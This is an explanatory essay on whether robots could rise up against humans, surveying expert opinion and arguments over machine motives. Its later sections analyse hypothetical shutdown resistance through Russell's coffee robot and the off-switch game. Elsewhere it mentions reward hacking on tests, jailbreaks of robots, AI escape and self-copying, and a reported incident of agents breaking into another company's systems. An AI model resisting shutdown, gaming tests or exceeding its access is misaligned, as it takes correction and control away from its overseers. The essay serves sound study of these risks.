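# Could robots rise up against humans? The arguments about machine motives and robot bodies

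## What a robot uprising would require

In a robot uprising, machines would act together, by force and against people's will. Karel Čapek's 1920 play *R.U.R.* introduced both the word "robot" and the idea of a robot uprising, which films such as *The Terminator* and *The Matrix* later took up. Roboticists and computer scientists long treated the idea as fiction. Some now take parts of it seriously, though they disagree about which parts.

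A robot is a machine that senses its surroundings and acts on them physically under computer control. Driverless taxis and vacuum cleaners that navigate by themselves are robots, but chatbots are not. A humanoid is a robot with a roughly human shape, usually with two legs, two arms and hands. Robot uprisings in films usually involve humanoids, but the term would also cover an uprising of driverless delivery vans.

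An AI agent is a program, usually built on a language model (the kind of system behind ChatGPT), that plans and takes actions through software tools or a robot. Embodied AI is AI that perceives and acts through a physical machine. Perlo, Robey and colleagues (2025), in *Embodied AI*, place it where agents and classical robots overlap, since it has both a body and autonomy, while many factory arms have little autonomy and many agents have no body. They also concede that companies use the term partly as marketing, to set new products apart from older robotics.

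A robot uprising is different from an AI takeover, in which AI systems gain decisive power over people, with or without robots or violence. If two hundred security robots at a port, all running the same faulty update, drove the dockers out and held the gates until their batteries ran flat that evening, that would be a robot uprising but not an AI takeover. A takeover could happen without any robot using force if governments and companies handed their budgets, power grids and police dispatch to AI systems because the systems did the work better, and after twenty years no one could overrule them.

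### How an AI system gets its behaviour, and how it steers a robot

Engineers used to program robots step by step, and those robots carry out the steps in their programs. Developers of present-day AI systems instead start with a neural network, a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers, and train it on a huge amount of text. At each point in the text, the network predicts the next token, which is a word or a piece of one. A training algorithm then adjusts the numbers to make the token that actually comes next slightly more probable. After trillions of these corrections, the network can continue almost any text plausibly, including text in which people reason, make plans or deceive one another.

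In the next stage, developers give the model tasks, such as solving a mathematics problem with a known answer or writing a program that has to pass a test. They score the attempts, and the algorithm adjusts the model's numerical parameters so that the model more often does what it did in the high-scoring attempts. This is called reinforcement learning, and the score is called the reward. Developers choose the texts, the tasks and the scoring rule, but they don't directly specify the tendencies the model develops. For example, if a test checks only whether a program prints the right answers, a model can earn full reward by writing a program that prints those answers without computing them.

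In this debate, a "motive" is whatever makes a system steer towards some outcomes and away from others. It doesn't require feelings or consciousness. A chess program has a motive in this sense, since it steers towards checkmate. Developers have to run experiments to find out what motives a trained model has.

The same machinery can move a robot arm. Perlo and colleagues describe how a vision-language-action model controls a robot by predicting the next token. When someone asks the robot to put a cup in the sink, the software turns the request and the camera picture into tokens. The network then predicts more tokens, some of which stand for actions such as moving the gripper two centimetres left or closing it. The motors carry these out, the camera takes a new picture, and the cycle repeats, often several times a second. Developers train such models largely on recordings of robots doing tasks,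 many of them made while a person controlled the robot remotely. Other designs use a language model only as a planner, which picks from ready-made skills such as "walk to the door" while conventional software controls balance.

Some of a language model's faults remain when it controls a robot. Perlo and colleagues cite experiments in which researchers found that commercially available four-legged robots and driving assistants are vulnerable to jailbreaks (inputs that get a model to ignore its safety training), just as chatbots are. Skills are harder to transfer, because models that learn in simulation often fail to act as intended in the physical world, a problem roboticists call the reality gap.

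### Four questions

In films about robot uprisings, machines turn on people, defeat them, and then stay in charge of the planet. For that to happen, the answers to four questions would all have to be yes.

1. Would machines want to oppose people? They would need motives that conflict with what people want, and strongly enough to act on.
2. Would they gain by it? A system whose goals differ from ours might still get more of what it steers towards by trading, or by doing as it is told, than by fighting.
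3. Could they act physically? Force against people takes machines that can move, grip, carry and survive damage outside a laboratory.
4. Could they last without people? Robots need electricity, spare parts and replacements, and at present human workers supply nearly all of these.

A full robot uprising would require machines to have a motive, a prospect of gaining from a revolt, and the ability to maintain their power supply afterward. Without a motive, they would not revolt. With a motive but no prospect of gain, they would have reason to wait or bargain, and if they misjudged their prospects and attacked anyway, people would defeat them. If they won but could not repair equipment such as electrical transformers, they would stop working within weeks or months.

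An uprising would require all four conditions, so a person can think each one fairly likely and an uprising unlikely. If each condition has a 50% chance of being met, given that the earlier ones are, the chance of all four is ½ × ½ × ½ × ½, or about 6%. At 90% each, it is about 66%. Each estimate has to assume the earlier conditions are met because meeting one can make another more likely. Machines good enough to run power stations and factories on their own would also be better at fighting and have less to lose by it, so multiplying four estimates made separately will give a total that is too low.

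Lesser harms need fewer of the four, as some invented cases show.

| Event | Motive against people | Gain from conflict | Physical force by robots | Survival without people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robots overthrow people and stay in charge | needed | needed | needed | needed |
| Robots revolt and people put the revolt down | needed | not needed | needed | not needed |
| AI systems seize power through software while people keep the machines running | needed | needed | not needed | not needed |
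| A person sends armed drones against a crowd | not needed | not needed | needed | not needed |
| An AI system blacks out a country as a side effect of its task | not needed | not needed | not needed | not needed |

The slow handover of budgets and power grids might also need none of the four. Reinhard Karger of the German Research Centre for Artificial Intelligence described something like the blackout to Euronews for *The 'Terminator scenario'* (2026). According to newmoney's *Τεχνητή νοημοσύνη*, which relays the interview, he imagined a system that escapes its protected environment and disrupts electricity, telecommunications and banking, so that payments fail and food runs short. He thought that today's systems already make such an event impossible to rule out. He also thought it could happen without malice, because people misjudged the system or the task, and that it would not necessarily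 end humanity.

Experts rate harms on this lower level as quite likely. IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn* covers a study in which two MIT groups questioned 272 specialists from 37 countries over three anonymous rounds in late 2025. The panel judged 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk more than 10% likely to cause a catastrophe by 2030. The study defined a catastrophe as more than a million deaths or losses above $100 billion, which is a low bar by the standards of the uprising debate. The experts were most concerned about weapons and cyberattacks, followed by the centralisation of power, and people can cause both kinds of harm with obedient machines.

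### How experts answered in 2012 and 2014

In 2012, Live Science's *Science Fiction or Fact* rated the plausibility of a "robopocalypse" at two out of four. Shlomo Zilberstein, a computer scientist at the University of Massachusetts, said the technology to build a world-destroying system already existed. He was not very worried, because he thought no nuclear power would trust its warheads to software that might contain a bug, and that near-future machines would have narrow abilities and would not replace a military general. Michael Dyer of the University of California, Los Angeles, expected machines to replace humans eventually, perhaps violently, and imagined robots at a power station refusing an order to cut power to a robot factory.

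The site gave its middling score because it assumed that military leaders and companies would probably not be so stupid as to give catastrophic weapons and critical industries a high degree of autonomy. That assumption leaves open what the machines could do if people were less careful. Zilberstein's point about narrow abilities is also weaker now that a single language model can write software, plan a project and direct a robot.

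Two years later the journalist Dylan Love tried to interview roboticists about a robot takeover, and four leading figures declined. A fifth told him on background that people in the field feared for their credibility and thought the matter had already been explained well enough. The Journal's *Is a Terminator-style robot apocalypse a possibility?* reports the answers he did get. Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, did not ever expect an uprising, because he saw no prospect of machines surpassing human intelligence in the foreseeable future. Andra Keay, who ran the industry group Silicon Valley Robotics, expected a good deal of economic and ethical upheaval but no head-on conflict. Jorge Heraud, head of a farm-robot company, saw nothing to worry about "for a long while". The physicist and author Louis Del Monte also ruled out a war, at least early on, though he thought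 self-aware machines might come to see people the way we see harmful insects.

The sample was small, with a lawyer, a physicist and several people from the robot business, and the refusals made it smaller. Calo did give a sign that can be checked, saying that robots would be on their way to general intelligence, and to being dangerous, if they became more multipurpose and more aware of context. In 2025, Perlo and colleagues mentioned robots that unpack groceries with little prior context, which is a small step in that direction.

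### Where opinion stands in late 2026

The broadest evidence comes from AI Impacts, a research group that has surveyed AI researchers since 2016. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) describes the fourth survey. The group wrote to 19,874 addresses of people who had published at six leading AI venues in 2023, and analysed 1,580 responses. Respondents gave an average chance of 18.3% that future AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. The median was 10%, up from 5% a year earlier. The average is higher than the median because a minority gave high estimates. When the group pooled three wordings of the question, 51% of respondents put the chance at 10% or more, and 26% put it at 25% or more.

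There are good reasons not to rely heavily on these figures. Only about a tenth of those invited replied, and staff of the leading AI companies were probably under-represented. The wording of questions can also change the answers a lot. The researchers gave even odds that machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042, but when asked when every occupation could be automated, they put the even-odds date at 2098. The answers also date from December 2024, although AI Impacts published them only in September 2026, so they predate the July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face.

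The question also covered far more than robots. Someone who expects an engineered virus, or a slow loss of control to software, could answer 25% and still think a robot uprising absurd. In an earlier forecasting tournament, which IDM also mentions, the estimate for extinction from AI this century was near 3%, but that question was narrower because it left out humanity's loss of power.

Public statements have become starker since the summer. In September Jacob Coxon resigned from the AI company Anthropic, warning that AI could kill everyone, and his colleague Evan Hubinger put the chance of that within ten years above 10%. Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate and pioneer of neural networks, called 10% "not an unreasonable estimate" and added that nobody knows how to estimate it (International Business Times, *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans*). Paul Christiano,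 an AI safety researcher, saw "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control very soon (Chivers, 2026, *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning*).

Palisade Research, a non-profit, published interviews with twelve current and former employees of the big AI laboratories. SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* reports that Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, likened the odds of extinction to a coin toss, while Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind put them at 10% or more, which he called absurdly high. Palisade admits that it found its interviewees through its own contacts and that safety staff are over-represented.

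The alarm continued into November. Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, reported a new survey in which more than half of the AI researchers favoured slowing or stopping work on the most advanced systems. On 24 November, Yoshua Bengio, another pioneer of the field, spoke of a race towards "huge dangers" (CBS News, *"We're racing towards huge dangers," AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio says*, 2026).

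Many specialists reject all this. Philip Ball, a science writer, argues in *We're all going to die, but not from AI* that the AI industry itself has imposed the extinction story on the public. Toby Walsh, a professor of AI in Sydney, ranked five ways AI might kill everyone for CNA's *How would AI kill all humans?*. None of them is a robot uprising, and he thinks the most likely is that people destroy their own societies with AI's help. He objects that doomsday arguments confuse intelligence with power. Even a superintelligence that wanted to cover the world in factories, he says, would still have to deal with planning permission, courts and protesters.

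In Scripps News' *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers*, Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, says he thinks human extinction is the most likely outcome. He names robots that build more robots as one possible point of no return, but holds that the route hardly matters, since a system far cleverer than people would find methods they cannot foresee. Eric Xing, a professor of machine learning at Carnegie Mellon University, calls that sort of appeal "handwaving" and wants a chain of physical evidence before anyone legislates on it. Soares's argument may or may not hold for AI takeover in general, but it gives little support to the idea of a robot uprising, which depends on a particular method. Robots would have to overpower people and then keep themselves running, and engineers can compare both requirements with existing machines.

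## The case that machines have no motives of their own

Some critics think robots would never rise up, because no machine would have a reason to. In their view, a robot could be stronger, faster and cleverer than any person and still do only what people had set it to do. If it caused harm, they would blame its makers and users.

### Wiener and Samuel in 1960

Norbert Wiener, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in living things and machines. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960), published in *Science*, he argued against the popular belief that a machine can produce only what people have put into it.

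His main example was a checkers program from IBM. A simple program of this kind rates each possible move by adding up a few factors, each multiplied by a weight:

score = w₁ × (pieces gained) + w₂ × (mobility of the pieces) + …

The program then plays the move with the highest score. If the programmer keeps the weights fixed, the program plays rigidly, and an opponent can beat it with the same trick again and again. The learning version used the record of past games to work out which weights best matched the wins, then played with those. After 10 to 20 hours it could beat its programmer. Wiener concluded that the makers of such machines do not fully control them, because they do not choose the final weights and cannot foresee the play.

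He also worried that a machine may finish its task before anyone understands what it is doing, and that people may give it the wrong purpose. If someone programs a bottle factory for maximum output, he wrote, the owner may go bankrupt on unsaleable bottles before he learns that he should have stopped six months earlier. A machine that learned push-button warfare from a war game might win on points but destroy the country it was defending. People therefore had to be sure they gave a machine "the purpose which we really desire". According to Pessimists Archive's *The Original AI Doomer*, he had already predicted in a 1949 article, which The New York Times never printed, that machines would do what people ask, which may not be what people ought to ask.

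Wiener compared machines to slaves. Owners want a slave to be both intelligent and obedient, but a slave cannot be completely both. He thought that as machines improved, they came closer to dominating people, as the Victorian writer Samuel Butler had predicted.

Arthur Samuel, the IBM computer scientist who had written the checkers program, replied in *Science* that September. In the passage reproduced in Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes*, he wrote that a machine "does not possess a will" and that, apart from occasional malfunctions, its output contains only what people put in. He argued that any intentions it seems to have are the programmer's, or subsidiary ones derived from them by the programmer's rules. Anyone who thought otherwise, he wrote, had to believe either in magic or that the human will is an illusion and people act as mechanically as machines.

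This is a good answer to the comparison with slaves, because a checkers program has no life of its own that it wants back. It is also a partial answer on originality. Samuel did not choose the final weights, but he wrote the rule for finding them and made winning the aim, so the weights served his purpose. But the passage leaves Wiener's warnings about speed and purpose unanswered. If a machine returns only what people put in, it will also return their mistakes, and the bottle factory can ruin its owner without having a will.

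Samuel's choice between magic and illusion is less convincing. Someone who thinks the brain is a physical system can hold that the human will is both real and mechanical. On that view, a machine could also have a will without magic.

Samuel and Wiener were closer than their exchange suggests. Commenting two decades later on an older paper of Wiener's, Samuel (1981), in *The Future of Automatic Machinery*, called his late opponent's fears almost paranoid and "largely unjustified". But he also quoted Wiener's earlier view that the dangers of machines came from human "stupidities and shortcomings" and not from an independent will. In one draft, Samuel added that this conclusion was still valid. They could therefore agree that machines had no independent will and still disagree about how dangerous such machines might be.

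Samuel's formula fits today's language models less well than it fitted his checkers program. Everything they do still comes, loosely speaking, from what people put in, although that now includes more text than anyone could read. But Samuel found the formula reassuring because a programmer had specified the intentions in advance, and that is no longer true.

### The argument from evolution

Steven Pinker, a Harvard psychologist, uses biology to explain why so many people expect a clever machine to want power. His explanation appears in Popular Science's *We're told to fear robots*, which he adapted from his 2018 book *Enlightenment Now*. Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Facebook, and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador gave a similar explanation in 2019 in Scientific American's *Don't Fear the Terminator*.

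1. Intelligence is the ability to find means to a goal. It does not supply the goal.
2. Natural selection supplied the goals of animals. Those that protected their own lives, and in some species those that won fights for rank, left more offspring.
3. The same process produced human intelligence, so in people intelligence comes together with a wish to survive and often with a wish to dominate. People then mistake this combination for a law of nature.
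4. Engineers design AI systems, which have not been through natural selection. A system will therefore have no survival instinct or urge to dominate unless someone adds one.
5. Engineers have no need to add either, so even a very intelligent machine would not try to take over.

Pinker compares the fear of clever machines to a worry that jet planes, because they fly better than eagles, will one day swoop down and seize our cattle. In a 2015 essay quoted in Shermer's *Artificial Intelligence Is Not a Threat—Yet* (2017), he accused the pessimists of projecting "a parochial alpha-male psychology" onto machines. LeCun and Zador write that intelligence no more creates a drive to dominate than horns do. The argument does not require AI systems to have goals. *The Selfish Machine*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that one of two equally smart entities might have no aims and sit idle.

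LeCun and Zador conclude from studies of intelligent animals that dominance is linked more to testosterone than to intelligence. Female Asian elephants live in close cooperative groups without clear hierarchies, while the males, which are presumably no cleverer, fight over mates. Female orangutans don't seek dominance either, though the males sometimes fight. LeCun and Zador add that the people who seek power are rarely the smartest.

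The animal studies are quite good evidence that intelligence is separate from the drive to dominate. They don't show that it is separate from self-preservation, since a female elephant with no interest in rank will still defend her life. Conflict doesn't require a wish to dominate either. Elephants kill several hundred people a year in India, often after herds enter fields to eat the crops.

LeCun and Zador's claim is also narrower than their title suggests. They expect people to turn AI into weapons, and they can imagine armies of superintelligent robots fighting a third world war, but they insist that humans would command those robots.

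The weakest part of the argument is the idea that a machine has only the drives that someone deliberately adds. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, disputed this in a 2019 debate with LeCun, arguing that a machine may need to survive to reach almost any other goal. Human drives might also enter through the way developers now build AI. Although natural selection did not shape language models, they learn to continue text written by people it did shape. Those people bargained, threatened and clung to life, and wrote a great deal about it. A model that can continue such text does not necessarily act on it, and researchers have since tested whether models do. Still, LeCun and Zador wrote before most of the public had used a language model, and their article does not address this possibility.

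Pinker addresses Wiener's worry about purpose, which Samuel does not do in the passage above. In the modern version, an AI told to maintain the water level behind a dam floods a town, or one told to make paper clips turns everything into paper clips. Pinker calls these stories self-refuting. They require people clever enough to build an all-powerful machine but foolish enough to put it in charge without testing it, and a machine that can rearrange matter but cannot work out what a simple request means. Pinker considers interpreting a speaker's intentions in context and balancing conflicting goals to be part of intelligence.

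Chatbots have partly borne him out, since they usually understand what a user means by a loosely worded request. But a system can understand an intention without acting on it, just as a swindler understands what his victim wants. A model that has learned to print a test's answers might be able to explain that the developers wanted a real solution, and still print the answers. Better understanding keeps a system from taking requests too literally, but it does not guarantee that training has produced the aim the developers had in mind.

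### Robots without needs

Margaret Boden, a philosopher of AI at the University of Sussex, argued that computers have no reason to care whether they reach a goal, because they have no needs. In *The Margaret Boden Lecture 2018*, Boden (2018) said that people use their intelligence to satisfy needs as well as to reach goals. Needs such as food or company are much the same in everyone, and they are the reason people care about anything. Goals vary from person to person, and people accept them only in relation to their needs. For example, someone might train for years as a pianist because she needs respect, company, or money to eat.

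Her essay *Robot says*, based on the lecture, compares AI to John Marcher, a character in Henry James's novella *The Beast in the Jungle*. For years Marcher is helpful and considerate to his friend May Bartram, much as someone who cared about her would be, but she has never really mattered to him.

If Marcher could be considerate for years without caring, a machine could presumably be destructive for years without caring either. The Conscious Entities blog post *Meh bots* (2018) grants that no current computer has anything quite like human motivation, but says Boden does not convincingly explain why computers could never have it. It adds that she perhaps does not engage enough with the possibility of a robot takeover.

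Harvey (2024) reaches a similar conclusion from the history of engineering. He argues that AI developers have overwhelmingly built tools for people to use, and that these tools have no agency or motivations of their own. He therefore attributes the risks entirely to human users and says the robots "could not care less". His argument is about what developers have built so far, so it does not rule out someone building machines with motives of their own.

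### A body that would supply a motive

In *Homeostasis and soft robotics in the design of feeling machines*, Man and Damasio (2019), two neuroscientists at the University of Southern California, observe that engineers often define intelligence as the ability to achieve goals, without asking whose goals they are. They propose that an intelligent agent in an unpredictable world should have self-preservation as its own overarching goal.

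Living things pursue that goal through homeostasis, which keeps internal conditions such as temperature and chemical balance within the limits that allow life. In animals with minds, feelings are the experience of the body's state, and they guide behaviour. Hunger gets an animal to look for food before it starves. Man and Damasio suggest building robots on the same principle from soft materials. Science News' *A will to survive might take AI to the next level* quotes their view that today's robots "lack feelings" because nobody designs them to represent their own internal state in a way they could experience. In a lecture that HSE University reported, Damasio said that robots must become vulnerable to become human-like.

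Suppose a robot of this kind is carrying boxes when a sharp edge tears its skin. Sensors register the tear, the reading moves outside the safe range, and the controller searches for actions that will bring it back. The robot puts the box down and goes to repair itself. A robot vacuum cleaner seems to do something similar when it returns to its charger, but its designers make it do so to keep floors clean. Man and Damasio want a robot that puts staying intact first and evaluates its other actions partly by how they affect its own condition.

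A robot that has to regulate itself would be a direct exception to Boden's argument, because it would have something like needs. The idea also weakens LeCun and Zador's claim that engineers have no need to add a survival drive, because Man and Damasio expect machines with one to work better across a range of environments.

Their paper is a proposal, though, and self-preservation is very different from revolt. A robot that avoided damage would also avoid most fights, particularly with the people who repaired it. The danger would come when people wanted to scrap it. The robot's controller could protect its skin whether or not a tear hurt, so this behavior would not show that the robot felt anything.

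### Feeling, wanting and pursuing

Writers who say that machines have no motives may mean that machines feel nothing, want nothing, or pursue nothing. A machine feels something if it has experiences such as pain or hunger. It wants something, in Boden's sense, if the outcome matters to it. It pursues something if it steers towards an outcome and adjusts when it meets obstacles. A heat-seeking missile pursues an aircraft by following it through its turns, although the missile presumably feels nothing and wants nothing.

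Boden argues that computers want nothing because their goals are "empty of feeling". LeCun and Zador deny that machines will want power, but they accept that machines can pursue whatever goals people set. The philosopher Alva Noë goes furthest, writing in *Rage against the machine* that computers "don't actually do anything". In his view, they don't play games or even compute, though people can do all sorts of things with them.

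An uprising requires only that robots pursue a goal. If the faulty update at the port has marked every docker as an intruder, the security robots may block the gates, follow people who run and close the gaps when someone breaks through. They could do all this without anger or ambition, and the dockers would be no safer. Noë's claim would rule out an uprising if it meant that machines can't pursue goals in this way. But he seems to be making a point about what deserves to count as an action, and a chess program can still beat someone who agrees that it doesn't really play.

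Robots that wanted nothing would have no grievance or cause to keep an uprising going, so they would go back to checking passes once engineers had corrected the update. Human rebels rarely stop so easily. It is less certain that the machines would let engineers make the correction, because a system that pursues a goal might resist changes that would keep it from reaching that goal.

### The position in 2025 and 2026

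Boden's publicly reported view had not become more cautious by the time she died in the summer of 2025. The New York Times' *Margaret Boden, Philosopher of Artificial Intelligence, Dies at 88* (2025) quoted her 2018 answer to whether robots would take over: "they certainly won't want to".

Others have made the evolutionary argument conditional. The editor S. Abbas Raza wrote in his answer for Edge's *What Do You Think About Machines That Think?* (2015) that only a fully Darwinian process could give a machine purposes of its own. He meant this as reassurance, but selection works on anything that copies itself with variations, including software, so his argument also gives a reason to worry if AI systems ever start to evolve.

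Quillette's *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (2026) starts from that idea. Its author and the philosopher Simon Friederich had replied in an earlier paper to Dan Hendrycks, an AI safety researcher who argues that natural selection will make AI systems selfish. They answered that developers treat AI more as breeders treat dogs. People decide which systems to keep and copy, and they can select for obedience and against aggression. In a recent paper in *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, the biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels similarly contrast breeding with open environments where nobody controls reproduction. They think AI that could evolve might become dangerous well before it reached human-level intelligence.

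The comparison with breeding is more accurate than the claim that AI has undergone no selection, because training keeps whatever scores well. It is also less comforting, because breeders get other traits along with the ones they select for. Those who chose bulldogs for their flat faces also produced dogs that struggle to breathe. Domestic animals can also escape, and the Quillette author and Friederich agree with Hendrycks that superintelligent systems that reproduced without human supervision could gravely endanger human societies.

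Over many generations, selection could favour the AI systems that were hardest to delete. For this to happen, the systems would have to copy themselves onto computers that their developers did not control and keep obtaining computing power. The copies would also have to differ in ways that affected which of them lasted. The Quillette article treats this as further off than Müller, Steels and Szathmáry suggest.

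## The case that ordinary goals would set machines against people

Pinker, LeCun and Zador expect a machine to have no wish to survive or dominate unless someone adds one. Other researchers argue that nobody would need to add one, because a machine that planned well for a harmless task could find that staying on, keeping that task and gathering resources would help it succeed. People who wanted to switch it off, change its task or use the same resources would then be obstacles. Wiener worried about machines with the wrong purpose, but on this argument a fairly ordinary purpose could bring a machine into conflict with people.

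### Instrumental goals

An instrumental goal is one that a system pursues because it helps achieve another goal. A medical student and a round-the-world sailor want different things, but both benefit from savings and good health. Steve Omohundro, a computer scientist, applied this idea to machines in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008). He began with a chess-playing robot and argued that, without careful design, it would resist shutdown, break into other computers to copy itself, and acquire resources without regard for anyone's safety, and that it would do so only to win at chess.

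Nick Bostrom, a philosopher then at Oxford, made the best-known version of the argument in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012). His orthogonality thesis holds that almost any level of intelligence could be combined with almost any final goal. Pinker found nearly the same premise reassuring, but Bostrom finds it worrying because an intelligent machine need not care about people. His instrumental convergence thesis adds that some goals are useful as means to many different final goals in many situations, so many intelligent agents would probably pursue them.

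Staying on is the most obvious of these, since a machine can't calculate digits of pi or look after patients while it is off. Keeping the same goal is useful for a similar reason. Omohundro imagined an arsonist altering a machine that loves books so that it enjoys burning them. The machine would judge the change by its present goal, see that its future self would destroy the books, and try to prevent the alteration. Electricity, computing power and money also help, because they let the machine make more attempts and buy spare parts.

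A machine could do all of this without malice, just as a builder can drain a pond without having anything against the frogs. Bostrom's thesis does not settle whether a machine would do better by fighting people for resources than by trading with them.

The argument requires more than the minimal kind of motive. A thermostat steers towards a temperature, but it has no representation of its off switch, so it never acts to prevent being switched off. To resist shutdown for instrumental reasons, a machine has to predict that someone may switch it off, work out how that would affect its goal, and choose its actions accordingly. Omohundro also described the drives as tendencies that appear unless something counteracts them, so designers could try to counteract them.

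### The coffee robot

Stuart Russell, the Berkeley computer scientist who debated LeCun in 2019, summarizes the argument as "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead." Suppose a robot has a 95% chance of delivering a cup of coffee if nobody switches it off, and a 10% chance of being switched off on the way. If the robot can disable its off switch before it sets out, doing so raises its chance of delivering the coffee from 85.5% to 95%.

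- If it leaves the switch alone, its chance of success is 0.9 × 0.95 = 0.855.
- If it disables the switch, its chance of success is 0.95.

A robot that counts only delivered coffee will disable its off switch, even if someone is unlikely to press it. If the chance of a press is only 1%, leaving the switch alone gives a 0.9405 chance of delivering the coffee, which is still below the 0.95 chance with the switch disabled. The robot picks the option with the higher chance. It has no instinct for survival and may have no feelings about being off.

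Suppose the designers count a delivered coffee as 1 point and subtract a penalty for disabling the switch. Without the penalty, disabling the switch raised the robot's expected score from 0.855 to 0.95, a gain of 0.095, so any penalty above 0.095 reverses the choice. With a penalty of 0.1, disabling the switch is worth 0.85, which is less than 0.855, so the robot leaves it alone.

The 2019 Facebook debate that followed LeCun and Zador's article was largely about this penalty. Russell described a robot whose only reward came from fetching coffee, and said that its decision to stop anyone from switching it off followed from simple mathematics. LeCun did not really dispute the mathematics. Like Pinker, he doubted that people able to build a superintelligent machine would be foolish enough to leave safeguards out of its objective. He argued that engineers would add more safeguards when they saw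 bad behaviour they had not foreseen, much as societies pass laws. He also pointed out that once the coffee has arrived, the robot has no further reason to protect itself.

Russell was right about a robot with no penalty, and LeCun was right about one with a large enough penalty. They disagreed about how easily engineers could turn the first robot into the second.

LeCun's point about the delivered coffee works for a single errand, but not for a continuing job. Suppose the robot has to bring coffee every day for a year, with the same 10% chance each day that someone switches it off before it delivers, but now permanently. If it leaves the switch alone, it can expect to deliver fewer than nine cups. If it disables the switch on the first morning, it can expect to deliver about 347, so a one-off penalty for disabling the switch would have to exceed 338 points, not 0.095, to deter it.

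A robot penalized for disabling its off switch could still lock the door or persuade its owner that the switch is broken. Designers could respond by making shutdown attractive, but Nate Soares, Benja Fallenstein and colleagues pointed out in *Corrigibility* (2015) that a machine that values shutdown too highly has a reason to bring it about, for example by frightening people into pressing the button. The developers of a language model can't simply write a penalty into it. They would have to train the model to leave the switch alone, then find out whether it still did so in situations that the training did not cover.

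The drawbacks of disabling a switch may support LeCun's side, though. The attempt takes time and can go wrong. If it lowered the robot's chance of delivery from 0.95 to 0.85, the robot would leave the switch alone even with no added penalty for disabling it. People can create such drawbacks by watching their machines and quickly replacing those that misbehave, provided the machines can't avoid being caught.

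### A robot that is unsure what people want

Russell prefers to change what the robot is trying to do. In *The Off-Switch Game* (2017), he and three colleagues, led by Dylan Hadfield-Menell, studied a robot that tries to achieve whatever its owner wants but does not know exactly what that is.

Suppose the robot is clearing a garage and finds a stack of old boxes. It estimates a 60% chance that they hold rubbish, in which case throwing them out is worth 10 points to the owner, and a 40% chance that they hold family letters, in which case throwing them out is worth minus 20. The robot can throw the boxes out at once, leave them, or announce its plan and wait while the owner decides whether to switch it off.

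| Choice | Calculation | Expected value |
|---|---|---|
| Throw the boxes out at once | 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × (−20) | −2 |
| Drop the idea | 0 | 0 |
| Let the owner veto the plan | 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 | 6 |

Letting the owner veto the plan is best because she stops the robot only when the boxes hold letters. If the robot disabled its off switch, it would have only the other two choices and would lose 6 points. Unlike the coffee robot, which loses by being switched off, this robot benefits from the possibility because it learns something about what the owner wants when she presses the switch.

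For this result to hold, the robot must count the owner's gains and losses as its own and be uncertain about them. The owner must know what is in the boxes and veto the plan exactly when it would harm her. She must also be available, and asking her must lose fewer points than the 6 it gains.

The advantage of asking shrinks if the owner makes mistakes. Suppose she gives the wrong answer with probability e, whether the boxes hold letters or rubbish. Asking her is then worth 6 − 14e, which stays above zero until she is wrong about 43% of the time. The robot can tolerate so many mistakes because it is quite unsure what the boxes hold. If it were 95% confident that they held rubbish, throwing them out at once would be worth 8.5 and asking would be worth 9.5 − 10.5e, so it would do better to ignore an owner who was wrong more than about 10% of the time.

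Hadfield-Menell and colleagues recognised this difficulty. In their model, the robot has less reason to defer as it becomes more certain and as people become less reliable. Ryan Carey, in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2018), showed that a robot can also ignore its off switch if its designers have given it a wrong picture of what people might want. If they left out the possibility that anyone could care about old letters, for example, the robot would treat the owner's attempt to stop it as a mistake.

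The game corrects the simplest versions of the argument by showing that a capable machine need not resist shutdown. It doesn't show how to build such a machine out of a language model. Developers can train a model to ask before acting, but the model may learn to ask without learning to base its actions on the answer.

### Counting the goals that favour staying on

The coffee robot has one goal. *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2021), by Alex Turner and colleagues, proves a set of theorems about what would happen across many possible goals. They define power roughly as the ability to reach many different outcomes, and measure it by how well a system could do from its present position, averaged over a range of goals it might have.

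The main idea is based on counting. Suppose shutdown leads to one outcome, and staying on lets a machine choose among three others. There are 24 ways to rank the four outcomes from best to worst, and shutdown comes first in 6 of them. If every ranking is equally likely, the machine has a three in four chance of preferring to stay on. If staying on gives it 99 outcomes to choose from, the chance rises to 99 in 100.

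This supports Bostrom's thesis without assuming a survival instinct, but it depends heavily on the assumption that all preference rankings are equally likely. Developers don't choose a machine's preferences at random. If they train it to stop when asked, they are trying to produce rankings that are rare in the count. The theorem also concerns machines that choose perfectly, which real ones don't.

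Dmitri Gallow, a philosopher, tested Bostrom's claims with decision theory in *Instrumental Divergence* (2024). He imagined a machine with randomly chosen desires and found that it would tend to favour choices that leave less to chance, preserve its present desires, and give it more options later. He did not find a general tendency towards the other items on Bostrom's list, such as self-preservation and acquiring resources. He concluded that the tendencies he did find support the prediction of catastrophe only weakly.

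The counting example shows that staying on does not always give a robot more choices. If a robot would spend the rest of its working life in a locked cupboard, staying on leads to one outcome and so does shutdown, so random preferences favour staying on only half the time. In the theorem, the machine prefers to stay on because of what it could do afterwards.

David Thorstad, another philosopher, objects in *What Power-Seeking Theorems Do Not Show* (2024) that the theorems fall far short of proving the conclusion people draw from them. A machine that prefers being on to being off has a preference for power in Turner's sense, and so does one that chooses the corridor with three doors over the corridor with one. Neither machine needs to seek enough power to disempower humanity. Anyone predicting that would have to show that real systems will have goals that require that much power and will act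 on those goals.

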